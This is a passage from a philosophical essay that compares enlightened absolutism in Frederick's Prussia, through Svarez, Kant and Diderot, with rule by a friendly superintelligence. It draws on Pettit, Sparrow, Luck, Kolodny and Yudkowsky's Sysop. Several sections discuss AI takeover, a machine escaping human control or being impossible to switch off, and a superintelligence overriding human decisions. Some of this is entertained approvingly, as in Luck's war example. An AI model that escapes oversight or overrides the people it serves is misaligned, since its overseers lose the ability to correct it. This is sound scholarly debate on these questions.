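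The new code, which Frederick William II approved in March 1791, provided in § 6 of its introduction that a royal dictum in a pending civil case created no rights or duties. The code was due to take effect in June 1792, but the king suspended it that April. When Prussia annexed more of Poland in 1793 and needed a law to apply there, he revived the code but had it revised first. The revised version, which had about 19,000 articles and came into force in June 1794, omitted § 6. It also omitted a clause giving a law commission a part in legislation and another requiring all laws to serve the purpose of the state.

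Historians disagree about how much the ban on dictums would have mattered. In the Kammergericht volume, Müller presents it as a lesson from the Arnold affair that would have protected judges' independence if the king had not struck it out. Kuhli thinks it would have bound nobody. It was not strictly a ban, it did not cover criminal or disciplinary proceedings, and the code contained no remedy if the king ignored it. Svarez himself believed that judges and litigants had to obey an improper dictum even though it was not legally binding. They could ask the king to reconsider, but if he refused, the losing party had to wait for the next king and ask again.

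Kuhli's argument is more convincing. Only the king could have enforced the clause against himself, so it would not have reduced his power. Kuhli thinks it still had some value as a public record of how the monarchy had promised to behave, and even that evidently made the crown uncomfortable. One writer had already asked whether litigants could now resist a dictum, and in 1792 officials reported that peasants were refusing any services the new code did not require. With a revolution under way in France, the king's advisers did not want subjects to read more into the code than Svarez had put there.

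Some legal limits on the king's power survived. German History in Documents and Images' *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten* reproduces parts of the 1794 code, which left disputes and punishments to the courts and had ordinary judges decide even legal disputes between the head of state and his subjects. But the king could change the code.

Svarez could not bind the monarch by law, so he tried to influence him in other ways. In lectures to the crown prince in 1792 and 1793, he mentioned that mistreated subjects sometimes revolt, although he denied that they had any right to. He also warned the prince that posterity judges kings, and the prince already knew that his father had reversed a decision of Frederick the Great. Like Frederick, Svarez relied on the ruler's good sense, but he was less confident that the ruler would have it.

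### Kant on being made happy

Kant published his case against paternal government in *Theory and Practice* in 1793, while Prussia's new legal code was still suspended. He argues that the purpose of public law is to restrict each person's freedom just enough for it to coexist with everyone else's under a general law, not to make people happy. People disagree about what happiness is and change their own minds about it, so no common law could be based on it. From this he derives a principle of freedom: nobody can compel me to be happy according to *his* idea of other people's welfare. I may look for happiness in my own way as long as I leave others the same freedom.

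Kant then imagines a government founded on benevolence, like a father's towards his children. Its subjects would have to wait passively, relying on the ruler's judgment of how they ought to be happy and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism".

Kant ranks a kind paternal government below cruel ones because, he argues, it suspends the *whole* of its subjects' freedom and leaves them no rights. A tyrant who robs and imprisons people violates rights that they can still be said to have, whereas a paternal ruler treats them as beings who could not have any, like small children who cannot yet run their own lives. The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* describes such a despot as treating the country as his property and its citizens as children. Kant contrasts him with a "patriotic" ruler, who treats citizens as independent people who can decide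 for themselves what will make them happy.

Kant stated the underlying principle most fully in his *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He held that every human being has one innate right, freedom, which he defined as independence from being constrained by another person's choice, so far as this is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. People have this right because they are human, however badly they choose. If a ruler makes me healthy or prosperous against my will, the good result does not cancel the wrong, because I am now living according to his choice. The same point applies to Pettit's locked drinks cupboard, where what matters is whose will keeps it locked.

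For the same reason, Kant thinks that people cannot sign their freedom away. No contract can make someone stop being his own master, or turn him into something like a domestic animal that an owner may use as he likes, even if the owner promises not to maim or kill him. This would be Kant's answer to people who are content to live under a kind master and say so. He argues that a contract to have only duties and no rights would remove the right to make contracts, and so would invalidate itself. That doesn't seem to follow, because a person can validly use a power for the last time, as an official does by resigning. Kant would do better to rely directly on the innate right and say that it is not the kind of right its owner can sell.

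### The sovereign nobody may coerce

In the same essay, Kant denies that anyone may use force against the head of state. He argues that anyone who could rightfully coerce the head of state would be the real head, and the hierarchy would continue upward without end. Kant also holds that a ruler has a duty to make only laws to which a whole people *could* agree. A law creating a hereditary ruling class would fail this test, while a proportionate war tax would pass even if most people thought the war unnecessary, because the war might be unavoidable. The legislator, however, decides whether a law passes, and subjects who disagree may complain but must still obey the law.

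Pettit and Kant agree that a person who lives by another's choice is unfree, but they disagree about how to protect freedom. Kant sometimes comes close to Pettit's other ideas too. He says, for example, that people can accept having less than others if the cause is their own failings or bad luck, and not "the irresistible will of any outside party", which is nearly the tough-luck test. But Pettit places Kant with Rousseau in a branch of republicanism that kept the old idea of freedom and gave up the old means of protecting it, a constitution with divided powers and citizens who contest what their government does. The regress argument does not make Kant's position unavoidable, because it assumes that power must form a hierarchy with somebody at the top. If courts, assemblies and voters can each check the others, none of them has to be at the top, so the regress does not start.

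Kant and modern republicans also disagree about people who depend on others. Kant concludes that they should have no part in making the laws, while a modern republican would want the laws to make them less dependent. Kant gives the vote only to adult men who are their own masters, which excludes women, servants, shop assistants and barbers. Wig-makers qualify because they sell a product that belongs to them, while barbers only hire out their labour, though Kant admits that the line is hard to draw.

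Kant's attitude to Frederick is harder to reconcile with his attack on paternal government. In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), he called his own time the century of Frederick and praised the king as a ruler who could tell people to argue as much as they liked, about whatever they liked, provided they obeyed. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he distinguished who holds power from how they govern. He wrote that an autocrat can at least govern in a republican spirit, and mentioned that Frederick had *said* he was only the highest servant of the state.

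Taylor (2006), in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought*, argues that Kant meant all this and that it fits the rest of his theory, though some scholars have treated it as a passing infatuation or a compromise with the authorities. On Taylor's reading, Kant valued enlightened absolutism as a stage on the way to a representative republic, the only form of government he considered fully rightful. People begin in a state of "minority", unable to use their own understanding without someone else's direction. They can slowly grow out of it if they are free to publish and debate, but the debate will also upset people and threaten public order. A half-enlightened republic would be tempted to censor the debate, while a king with a large, disciplined army can safely let it continue.

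Taylor also explains why a king would accept a process that ends his own power. The king competes with other kings and needs money and capable subjects for his wars, so at each step it suits him to allow education, tolerate debate and gradually give up control over taxes and legislation. In Taylor's account, this absolutism is enlightened only insofar as it eventually ends itself.

This makes Kant more or less consistent. He objected to rulers who treat adults as children, but he could tolerate an unelected ruler who was helping to end that treatment. Tolerating such a ruler was risky. In October 1794 Frederick William II reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion and threatened him with unpleasant consequences if he continued. Kant promised to stop, "as Your Majesty's most loyal subject". When the king died in 1797, Kant considered himself released from the promise, and he later explained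 that he had worded it to lapse with the king's death.

### Diderot on two or three good reigns

Denis Diderot, the French philosopher who edited the *Encyclopédie*, had foreseen this kind of trouble twenty years earlier. Frederick had said that nothing was better than arbitrary government under just, humane and virtuous princes. The philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius quoted the remark with approval, and Diderot attacked it in the 1770s in his *Refutation of Helvétius*.

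Diderot replied that arbitrary government by a just and enlightened prince is *always* bad. He thought the prince's virtues were the most dangerous part, because they seduce people. A nation that has had good reason to love and obey one master gets used to it, and will go on doing so under his successor, who may be wicked or stupid. Two or three such reigns in a row, Diderot thought, would be among the worst misfortunes a nation could suffer, because happiness would lead its people to forget their rights completely. In his writings on Catherine the Great's Russia, he said that three rulers in succession like Elizabeth I would have brought the English into servitude without their noticing.

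Events in Prussia support part of this. Johann Heinrich Schulz was a freethinking pastor who preached in a pigtail instead of the wig required of Lutheran clergy. In 1783, under Frederick, Zedlitz cancelled the church authorities' penalties against him. The authorities tried again under Frederick William II, who wanted strict Lutheran orthodoxy. In May 1792 the Kammergericht decided by thirteen votes to twelve that Schulz was no longer a Lutheran preacher but was still a Christian one, and could keep his post. The king, who had rehabilitated the judges in the Arnold case six years earlier, removed Schulz anyway. He also fined the judges in Schulz's case three months' pay and barred them from ever being promoted, as Müller recounts in the Kammergericht volume.

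Frederick William did inherit his uncle's power and used it worse, but it is less clear that Frederick's virtues had made Prussians docile. Frederick William complained that his judges had lately adopted a tone he didn't like. The court's president, who had himself voted to dismiss Schulz, told the king that if judges risked punishment for their rulings, cowards and bribable hirelings would soon replace the honest ones. Forty-six years of Frederick's rule seem to have left the judges bolder. The danger in Prussia came mostly from the crown's unchecked power, which Frederick William would have inherited even if Prussians had not loved Frederick.

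Diderot also argued that a good despot, whoever succeeds him, takes away people's right to deliberate, to want something or not want it, and even to oppose him when what he orders is good for them. He granted that opposing one's own good may be foolish, but called the right to do so sacred. Without that right, he wrote, subjects are like a herd whose complaints nobody heeds, on the excuse that it is being led to rich pasture.

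### If the ruler never dies

Several of these arguments fail if the ruler never dies, seldom errs and cannot be corrupted, as might be true of a benevolent superintelligence. Svarez opposed royal dictums because kings do not know the law well enough and have no time to judge lawsuits, but a superintelligence could know every rule and hear every case at once. It could presumably have discovered how much water was reaching Arnold's mill. Treuherz's complaint about the luck of getting a kind prince and Diderot's warning about the successor would also no longer apply, unless somebody replaced or modified the ruler.

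But the Prussians' only real remedy also came from succession. The judges in the Arnold case were cleared because Frederick died. The judges in the Schulz case resumed their careers under the next king, and two of them later served as minister of justice. Kant could write about religion again because Frederick William died. Svarez advised a litigant with a bad dictum to wait for a new king, which is no use if there will never be one. A ruler that seldom errs might correct its few mistakes itself, more readily than a successor would. But if it failed to recognize a mistake, its subjects could not expect a successor to reconsider. Svarez tried to impress the crown prince with the threat of revolution and the judgment of posterity, but these would have little force against a ruler that nobody could overthrow and that would still be there when posterity judged it.

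Part of Kant's case is also weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence. He argued that happiness cannot be a basis for law because people differ about it and a law has to be general. A superintelligence would not need a general law, because it could work out what would make each person happy and arrange that person's life accordingly.

Kant's argument from independence still stands, because it does not depend on the ruler being mistaken. He says that paternal government is unacceptable "even if the ruler is benevolent". The strongest reply is that people may treat real children paternally, and that the gap in understanding between a superintelligence and an adult could be wider than the gap between an adult and a child. Kant can answer that the right to run one's own life does not depend on being cleverer than everyone else. Parents may decide for their children only until the children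 can direct themselves, and an adult who can direct herself has already passed that point, even if she does it less well than a superintelligence would. This answer seems right, but it depends on accepting that directing one's own life matters apart from how well the life goes, and anyone who denies that will find Diderot's rich pasture attractive.

Kant's argument, however, applies only to a ruler that imposes its own idea of happiness. A superintelligence might keep the peace under general laws that everyone could agree to, and leave people to live as they liked. By Kant's standards, it would be an autocrat governing in a republican spirit, and his ban on coercing the sovereign would protect the superintelligence as it protected Frederick. Pettit would still say that the superintelligence dominated everyone.

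Kant would at least expect such a ruler to prepare people to govern themselves. In Taylor's account, kings did this because they needed taxes and soldiers. A superintelligence would need neither from its subjects, so it would give up power only if it wanted to. Its subjects might not press it hard to do so. Kant blamed laziness and cowardice for people's habit of letting guardians think for them, but the habit is also sensible when the guardian is nearly always right.

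## Humans as the pets of a friendly AI

Kant thought that a person who signed away his freedom would become something like a domestic animal. People who write about artificial intelligence have made a similar comparison since 1970, when Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, suggested that computers might end up keeping humans as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has since argued that this would be slavery even if the computers were kind. Morgan Luck, also a philosopher, agrees that such a machine would dominate people but thinks this might not be so bad.

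### Minsky's lucky outcome

Minsky was talking to a reporter from *Life* magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) mostly describes a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform, roll to the top and nudge off a block. Minsky, who worked at MIT, expected much more, and his timing was wrong by decades. Darrach quotes him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, and with incalculable powers within months after that.

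The remark about pets ends a discussion of control. Darrach asked what would guarantee that machines making vital decisions for people would always consider their interests. Minsky answered that nothing would unless people provided a guarantee, which would not be easy. A programmer could make a computer test its decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer that wrote its own programs might, without any malice, write one that overrode the test. People might not be able to unplug it either, since Minsky compared switching off a system that runs a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply. Once computers got control, he said, humans might never get it back, and would survive "at their sufferance". He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

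Minsky, then, thought humans might become pets if they lost control and things went *well*. Some people like the idea. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet" and have someone take care of them all the time.

### Why it isn't enough to be consulted

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects to humans having an owner at all, even a kind one. He says that most people who worry about superintelligence concentrate on the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to ensure that future machines continue to care about human welfare. Sparrow supposes that this problem is solved, then applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination. The friendly machine would still dominate people, because it could interfere in their choices at will and nothing would force it to follow their interests.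 Their position would be like that of a pet that is free to roam the house only as long as its owner allows it.

A defender of the machine might say that it would ask people what they wanted and then find the best way to achieve it, acting as an executive that carries out human decisions. Sparrow connects this idea with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He partly agrees with it, because people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he says that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", and he stresses both nouns. "Reason" means that a government has to listen to reasons and justify itself in terms its citizens accept. "Hostage" means that if it fails to convince them, they can check its power and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

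Suppose a superintelligence wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. It spends a year consulting the people who live there and patiently answers every objection, but most of them still say no. An elected government that went ahead anyway might lose a court case or the next election, while the machine would risk nothing. If the machine abandoned the reservoir, the valley would survive because the machine had chosen to respect the residents' wishes, and it could choose differently next time.

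Sparrow points out that people worry about friendliness only because they expect a superintelligence to be able to defeat any attempt to limit its power. Making the machine friendly does not reduce that power. This seems to be the best point in the paper, and it also limits the argument to machines that humans could not overrule. Sparrow briefly considers a machine designed so that it could never want to harm people, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

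He also has a theory about why researchers have neglected all this. Many of them think of freedom as non-interference, and he suspects that this view is convenient for those whose funders already have a lot of power over other people. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the view is correct.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research really might lead to a superintelligence, people need to reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He doesn't say how likely that is, and admits he struggles to form an opinion. He also allows that there might be circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets, though he says they should regard the prospect as a threat and that the benefits would have to be spectacular. This concession changes the argument a good deal, because it treats the loss of freedom as a harm that enough benefit could outweigh. Sparrow gives no way of weighing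 that harm against, say, the end of most diseases.

The comparison with pets also brings in more than the argument needs. Sparrow's conclusion about freedom requires only that the machine could interfere with people if it wanted to. Pet owners have that power over their animals, but they also exercise that power when they buy and sell them, neuter them, shut them indoors and decide when to have them put down. Someone who recoils from being a pet may be recoiling from that treatment, which a friendly machine need not inflict. Sparrow also writes of the machine's "whims" and of people's fear that their luck might run out, but a machine with perfectly stable motives would have no whims, and people who knew this would have no reason to fear them.

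In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) finds it fairly easy to agree with Sparrow that AI systems would plausibly dominate people, whether or not they ever used their power, if they became numerous and capable enough and people handed them control of armies and economies. Bales therefore turns to the harder question of whether they would use that power. A footnote mentions a possible exception, in which a population of AI systems might set up institutions that prevented any of them from holding illegitimate power over humans, much as people set up courts and constitutions to restrain one another.

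That would be an improvement on a single unchecked ruler, but only machines would run the institutions. Humans would be like colonists under an empire with an excellent constitution. No official could harm them at will, but the empire's parliament could change the constitution without asking them. Lovett's procedural view might allow this arrangement, but Pettit's democratic one would not.

### Luck's parallel with God

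Luck begins by explaining why the best case matters. People board planes knowing that the plane might crash, because they will most likely arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was to be hijacked and released after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home without needing to know the odds of a crash. Sparrow's argument implies that even the best outcome of building a superintelligence would be bad in this way. If Sparrow is right, nobody needs to estimate the chances of making a superintelligence friendly, unless the alternatives to building one are even worse.

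Luck's reply goes roughly like this:

1. Sparrow argues that people should want to be free, that they should therefore not want anything to dominate them, and that a friendly superintelligence would dominate them. So they should not want one to exist.
2. God would have at least as much power over people as a superintelligence, and people would have no more control over how God used it.
3. By the same reasoning, people should not want God to exist.
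4. Anyone who does want God to exist must therefore reject one of the premises.
5. The premise to reject is that people should want to be completely free. They should want to be *optimally* free, which means as free as they can be while something could still interfere with them when that was right.
6. If a superintelligence would interfere only when it was right to, the freedom people lost under it would not be a reason to regret its existence.

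To avoid disputes between religions, Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal definition of God. God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good, since a being that knows what is best and has no irrational impulses will always do it. Sparrow's points about friendly machines all seem to apply to this God too. God's goodness does not give people control over God, because even if God consulted everyone before flooding the world, they could not depose God if they still objected.

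The parallel is a refutation only if the conclusion in step 3 is false, and a republican might accept that conclusion. The nineteenth-century Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote that if God really existed, it would be necessary to abolish him. Luck recognises this and addresses the argument to "pro-theists", who would like God to exist whether or not they think God does. He offers everyone else the example of distant aliens who could interfere with humans but are too wise and kind to do so unless it was right. Luck thinks it would be suspiciously self-centred to wish these aliens did not exist. That seems true, but the aliens, like Kramer's giant, are bystanders and not rulers.

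The parallel is stronger than Bakunin's example suggests, because many early republicans believed in God. Algernon Sidney, who objected to even the gentlest human master, thought liberty was a gift from God and did not regard God's rule as slavery. A believer can explain the exception by saying that God made people and so has a right to rule them. That explanation would not cover a superintelligence, because people would have made it. A secular republican cannot use the explanation even for God, because Pettit's definition of domination makes no exception for creators.

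A republican can reply more simply by treating domination as one bad thing among others. Pettit writes in his 2026 paper that the domination of a choice may always be bad as far as it goes. Someone could want God to exist, for the sake of justice or eternal life, and still think it a drawback that people would have a master. That person can value freedom while denying that it outweighs everything else. On this view, step 4 needs more argument.

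The two cases also differ in practice, because developers and governments can decide not to build a superintelligence, whereas no human being can decide whether God exists or do anything about God's power. Pettit says that a complaint of domination has to be addressed to someone who can put things right, whether or not they are to blame, so it could be sensible to object to a research programme but pointless to object to God. The parallel remains, because Luck is asking what people should *want*, but Sparrow's advice about research has no religious counterpart.

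Luck also suggests that Pettit may be on the other side. In 1997 Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he had described. But he was worrying that human beings might not be good enough to run a republic, not proposing that better creatures should run one for them.

### The war that the machine prevents

Luck supports the idea of optimal freedom by comparing two possible futures. In both, humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that transform human life. Despite the machine's efforts, people become extremely decadent and start to fear losing their luxuries. They decide to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the machine cannot act against humanity's interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the machine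 can act against humanity's interests where appropriate, and it prevents the war.

Luck says that the second future is better, although the machine dominates humanity in it and thwarts what humanity wants at the time, and it is hard to disagree. But the first future is also terrible by republican standards, because humans have unchecked power over everyone else in the galaxy and use it. Republicans have never objected to stopping an aggressor, but they care about who controls whoever stops it, so they would prefer a third future in which humans and aliens jointly controlled the machine. Luck can fairly reply that his example rules this out. Republicans then have to choose between accepting a master and allowing a massacre, and most of them would presumably accept the master. Sparrow could too, since he concedes that humans should perhaps become pets in some circumstances.

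Luck goes further and claims that if a friendly superintelligence would be bad, it would not be because people had less freedom, as long as the right kind of agent had reduced it. The story of the war does not establish this, because a loss can be justified and still be bad for the person who suffers it, as when a surgeon amputates a leg to save a patient's life. The machine would also have the same power over people in the centuries when nobody was planning a war. Even if that power were a worthwhile precaution, it would still leave them less free.

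The phrase "optimally free" is also hard to reconcile with Pettit's idea of freedom. Luck says that the right kind of dominator would give people as much freedom as possible without losing its ability to interfere when it should. That makes sense if freedom is non-interference, but a dominator's restraint does not make people any freer in Pettit's sense. For that, the machine would have to give up some of its ability to interfere, and it might then be unable to stop the war. Although Luck starts from the republican idea of freedom, his ideal ruler mostly provides freedom as non-interference.

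Luck thinks it would be wrong for the machine to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, and right for it to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. He admits that the cases in between are hard, though he expects a superintelligence to see the line much more clearly than people do. Even if the machine interfered only when it was right to, it might overrule two parents who sincerely believed it had made a mistake, and they would have nobody to appeal to. Luck could correctly say that they were wrong, but that would not answer their complaint, which is that they had no say in how something with total power over their family used it. The judges in the Arnold case had the same complaint against Frederick.

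So "interfering only when right" answers an objection to how the machine uses its power, but not the objection about control. It is harder to say whether the remaining objection matters very much. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* suggests one reason why it might. Epistocracy is rule by whoever is most likely to make correct decisions, and the paper argues that the most popular objections to it fail when the ruler is an AI that is more likely to be correct than any human or group of humans. It then objects that under any epistocracy a people, as opposed to its individual members, lacks an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. In Luck's better future the aliens survive, but humanity can take no credit for it. This objection concerns what a people achieves, not who has power over it, so it is not a republican one. But it has the advantage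 of applying even to a ruler that is always right.

Luck and Sparrow disagree little in practice. Luck says that developing a friendly superintelligence might be very bad, and he isn't confident that it would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. He only denies that its being a master would be enough to rule out developing it.

### Can a machine be anyone's superior?

Sparrow and Luck both assume that a machine can be a master in the way that a slave-owner is. The work of Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, gives some reason to doubt this. Kolodny thinks that Pettit has misdescribed what is wrong with slavery and caste. In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), he argues that people's rights against invasion and their interest in better lives do not, even together, explain some familiar moral complaints. He conjectures that these are complaints about being inferior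 to "another natural individual".

In Pettit's account of the theory, one person can be another's inferior in three ways. The other may have power over her, may have more power than she does over third parties, or may receive more respect and consideration for no good reason. The last need not involve power. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a society that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on Black people, though both deter equally well. White people gain no extra power or safety, but the law still ranks them higher. Kolodny accepts that such a difference may be unobjectionable if it is brief, narrow or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some deeper way.

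However, he confines such complaints to relations between natural individuals, and thinks ranking a person below a collective body such as a company or a state would be a kind of category mistake. People can still complain about being ruled by a state because, in a phrase Pettit quotes, the state is "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Their complaint is about ranking below the officials. Kolodny's remedies include requiring officials to act only for impersonal reasons, to live under their own decisions and to answer to the people they govern.

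Pettit replies that the words "master" and "servitude" refer to power, and to rank only as a consequence of power. Anything with a will can dominate, including a committee or an artificial agent, whether or not anyone would call it a superior. He also thinks Kolodny's ideal is too easy for the powerful to satisfy. On his reading of Kolodny, a stronger person can end someone's subordination by declining to use or endorse the power to dominate them. Nora's subordination would then end if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards her and even regretted the power the law gave him, but he would still dominate her.

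Kolodny's view seems to imply that rule by a machine might escape the complaint of inferiority, though this is an inference from his theory and he might resist it. A government run by a superintelligence would have no human officials for anyone to rank below. Everyone would also have equal influence over it, because no one would have any. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, note that Kolodny accepts some arrangements of this sort, such as lotteries, and also accepts laws inherited from the dead, who cannot be anybody's social superiors. They argue that automated systems cannot be social superiors either.

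Sparks and Jayaram argue that systems that issue traffic fines or assess loans cannot dominate people in Pettit's sense, because the systems have no wills. Governments could therefore use them to reduce the discretion of police officers and judges. This argument would not cover a superintelligent ruler, which would be an agent. Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge in a footnote that a highly advanced AI might have something equivalent to a will, in which case people could properly blame it for its decisions. So a suitably designed speed camera is acceptable on both Pettit's theory and Kolodny's, but the two theories differ about a superintelligence, which would dominate everyone on Pettit's view and apparently be no one's superior on Kolodny's.

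Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, considers the same inference about present-day algorithms and rejects it. An algorithm that decides who gets parole may be fairer than an official with full discretion, but whoever chose to deploy it still has power over the prisoners, so the social hierarchy remains. This is a good objection to most automated government. It applies less well to a superintelligence that nobody controls, because no one would hold the deployer's position, though its designers would need separate consideration. Oddly, a machine therefore looks better by Kolodny's standard the more completely it has escaped human control, even though that escape is what makes it a master by Pettit's standard.

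Kolodny has some ways to avoid the oddity. He allows a separate objection to alien power, and people would keep their claims against a machine that injured or neglected them. Some people could also still be inferior to others, if the machine gave them less power or regard.

Kolodny could also widen his theory to count a machine as a possible superior. He leaves out companies and states because, he says, it makes no sense to rank a person against a collective. But a superintelligence might well be a single agent that talked to people, remembered them and had a recognizable character, and it makes more sense to rank people below an agent like that. Darrach reported in 1970 that the researchers around Minsky expected a machine more intelligent than man to be a severe shock to man's sense of his own worth. That is a worry about rank, and it doesn't depend on the superior being flesh and blood.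 If Kolodny did widen his theory this way, the machine's goodwill might not be enough to prevent subordination. According to Pettit, Kolodny treats gratitude for the kind use of power as one form of submission, and people whom a superintelligence had cured and fed would very likely be grateful.

Pettit's account seems better on the main point. If a machine can lock people up whenever it decides to, they are at its mercy, and it would be strange to tell them they have no master because their jailer is not human. But Kolodny's theory does suggest that their condition would lack something that slavery had. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who says the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". A slave was under the owner's power, but was also the owner's property and social inferior, and the people around them knew it. Under a friendly superintelligence, perhaps only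 the power would remain. Sparrow can fairly call such a machine a master, but when he calls its subjects slaves, he relies on a horror that comes partly from the other things human owners did to the people they enslaved.

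## A superintelligence that stops people dominating one another

Sparrow compares life under a friendly superintelligence with being free, but many people are not free now. A wife whose husband controls all the money, a migrant whose employer keeps her passport, a shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection and anyone living in a police state are at the mercy of other people. A powerful enough superintelligence could end this. Republicans therefore have a reason of their own to want one, apart from what it might do for people's health or wealth.

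### Why the guardian needs guarding

Republicans think people need the state to be free, because without laws, Pettit says, domination would be widespread. He wants criminal, contract and tort law, plus special laws for families, workplaces, companies and prisons, where one side tends to have more power. Some laws protect people directly, while others, such as those that allow divorce and strikes, let people protect themselves. He includes welfare because people who cannot afford to refuse a contract may sign one that puts them in the other party's power.

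Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which make someone immune to a disease just by being in the blood. Real laws often work less well. A violent man can ignore a court order protecting his wife if the police are twenty minutes away. A superintelligence could stop him before he raised his hand, so he would have no power to hurt her, however much he wanted to.

Pettit's own doubts about human beings seem to support the same conclusion. He made the remark about god-like and machine-like creatures that Luck quotes while reviewing his proposals for a republican state. Some dealt with private domination, and the rest were meant to keep the state itself from dominating people. He feared that together they made "an unattainable wish-list" for human beings. Luck allows that the remark may be mere rhetoric, but says the rhetoric works only because such creatures seem more promising than humans.

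A superintelligence could deal with private domination better than any police force. But the proposals for controlling the state need citizens who can check their government, and nobody could check a superintelligence that governed them.

A state strong enough to protect people must itself be kept in check, and republicans have worried about despots more often than about private masters. Their remedy is popular control. Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* breaks this down into two conditions set by Pettit. Citizens must have influence over what the government does, and that influence must push it in a direction they want. A guardian that met both conditions would not be a master, but this superintelligence meets neither.

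### The Sysop

The best-developed proposal for such a guardian is the "Sysop Scenario" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. "Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer system. Yudkowsky (2001) introduced the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* by criticizing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are minds running on computers, and they live in communities called polises, each with its own operating system. Yudkowsky asked why these communities were all at peace.

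He thought they would be in trouble whether attack or defence turned out to be stronger. If attack is stronger and each new superintelligence founds a polis with its own values, most of them may be good, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and take over everyone it can reach. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If defence is stronger, a ruling class could create and torture trillions of victims in a "hell polis" whose defences nobody can break. In republican terms, the victims would be slaves whose owners no law could ever restrain.

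Yudkowsky's solution was a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would do whatever people asked unless that broke its rules, such as those against killing someone, taking more than a fair share of resources, or altering someone's mind without consent. In one version, everyone alive could choose between staying on Earth and taking an equal share of the Solar System. Anyone who created a new person might have to give that person enough resources to live on. This would go further than Pettit's welfare laws, since few people would ever need to accept a master in order to eat.

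People who disliked interference would hardly notice the Sysop. They could do anything they liked with the matter they controlled, but if they tried to make it into, say, a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that something omnipotent need not be meddlesome.

Judged only by relations between people, this arrangement is about as good as a republican could ask for. No adult would have any power over another adult's basic liberties, and everyone could look everyone else in the eye. The Sysop would also escape Kant's charge of paternalism. Luck may have something like this in mind when he writes of optimal freedom.

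Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that avoiding all domination in raising children would mean sacrificing more important things, including the intimacy of family life. She wants the least dominating arrangement that still allows good care. A sensible Sysop would presumably follow her advice and leave parents a good deal of power, so some private domination would remain.

Yudkowsky knew that people would object to so much power in one place. He answered that humans fear power because they evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that there is no reason to expect the same tendency in minds in general. He also said that the scenario was only his personal opinion and that the AI should decide. It should reject the scenario if, for instance, no single entity could be trusted with power, or if people's frustration at having a Sysop would outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises.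 He regarded all such objections as factual claims that the AI could investigate, even the claim that it is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule, which does not look like a factual claim.

The republican objection is that people would still have a master even if the Sysop turned out to be perfectly trustworthy and nobody minded having it.

### Yudkowsky's later views

Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work in general terms, telling readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. But parts of the Sysop idea survive in his later writing.

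In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky no longer started from a particular kind of government. He proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on those wishes where they agreed strongly enough. The result might be another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or a god, or the machine might shut itself down. His guess at a good outcome was a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, and that would work like laws of nature. The machine would not try to perfect every detail of people's lives.

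This gives people's wishes a much larger part in choosing the ruler, but those wishes are predicted. Yudkowsky says some of them might take years of education to appreciate, and others might be incomprehensible to the people who supposedly had them. He would not let a human use this method on a friend. He says that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions, because it would predict better and lack the human urge to meddle. Pettit wants power to answer to the interests people are actually ready to avow. A population that voted against the machine's plan would have no control over the machine if it predicted that wiser versions of them would have voted in favour.

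By early 2009, Yudkowsky was also worried about how powerful help affects people. In *Free to Optimize*, he imagines an AI that wants someone to have at least a million dollars. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the other $250. Her efforts make no difference to the result, even though she seems to have done nearly all the work, because the AI would have given her the whole million if she were going to earn nothing. An AI that gave everyone a million dollars and then left them alone would control her less, even though it would help her more.

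The essay adds that people will pray to anything that resembles a god. Many would have prayed to the Sysop of 2001, which stood ready to grant requests. Yudkowsky now preferred a world with better rules, stable enough for people to use as they use gravity, and otherwise "free of meddling gods". That would remove the temptation to beg and flatter, which republicans also dislike. Gravity, though, has no will. If the machine could still change the rules whenever it chose, people would still have a master, however unobtrusive.

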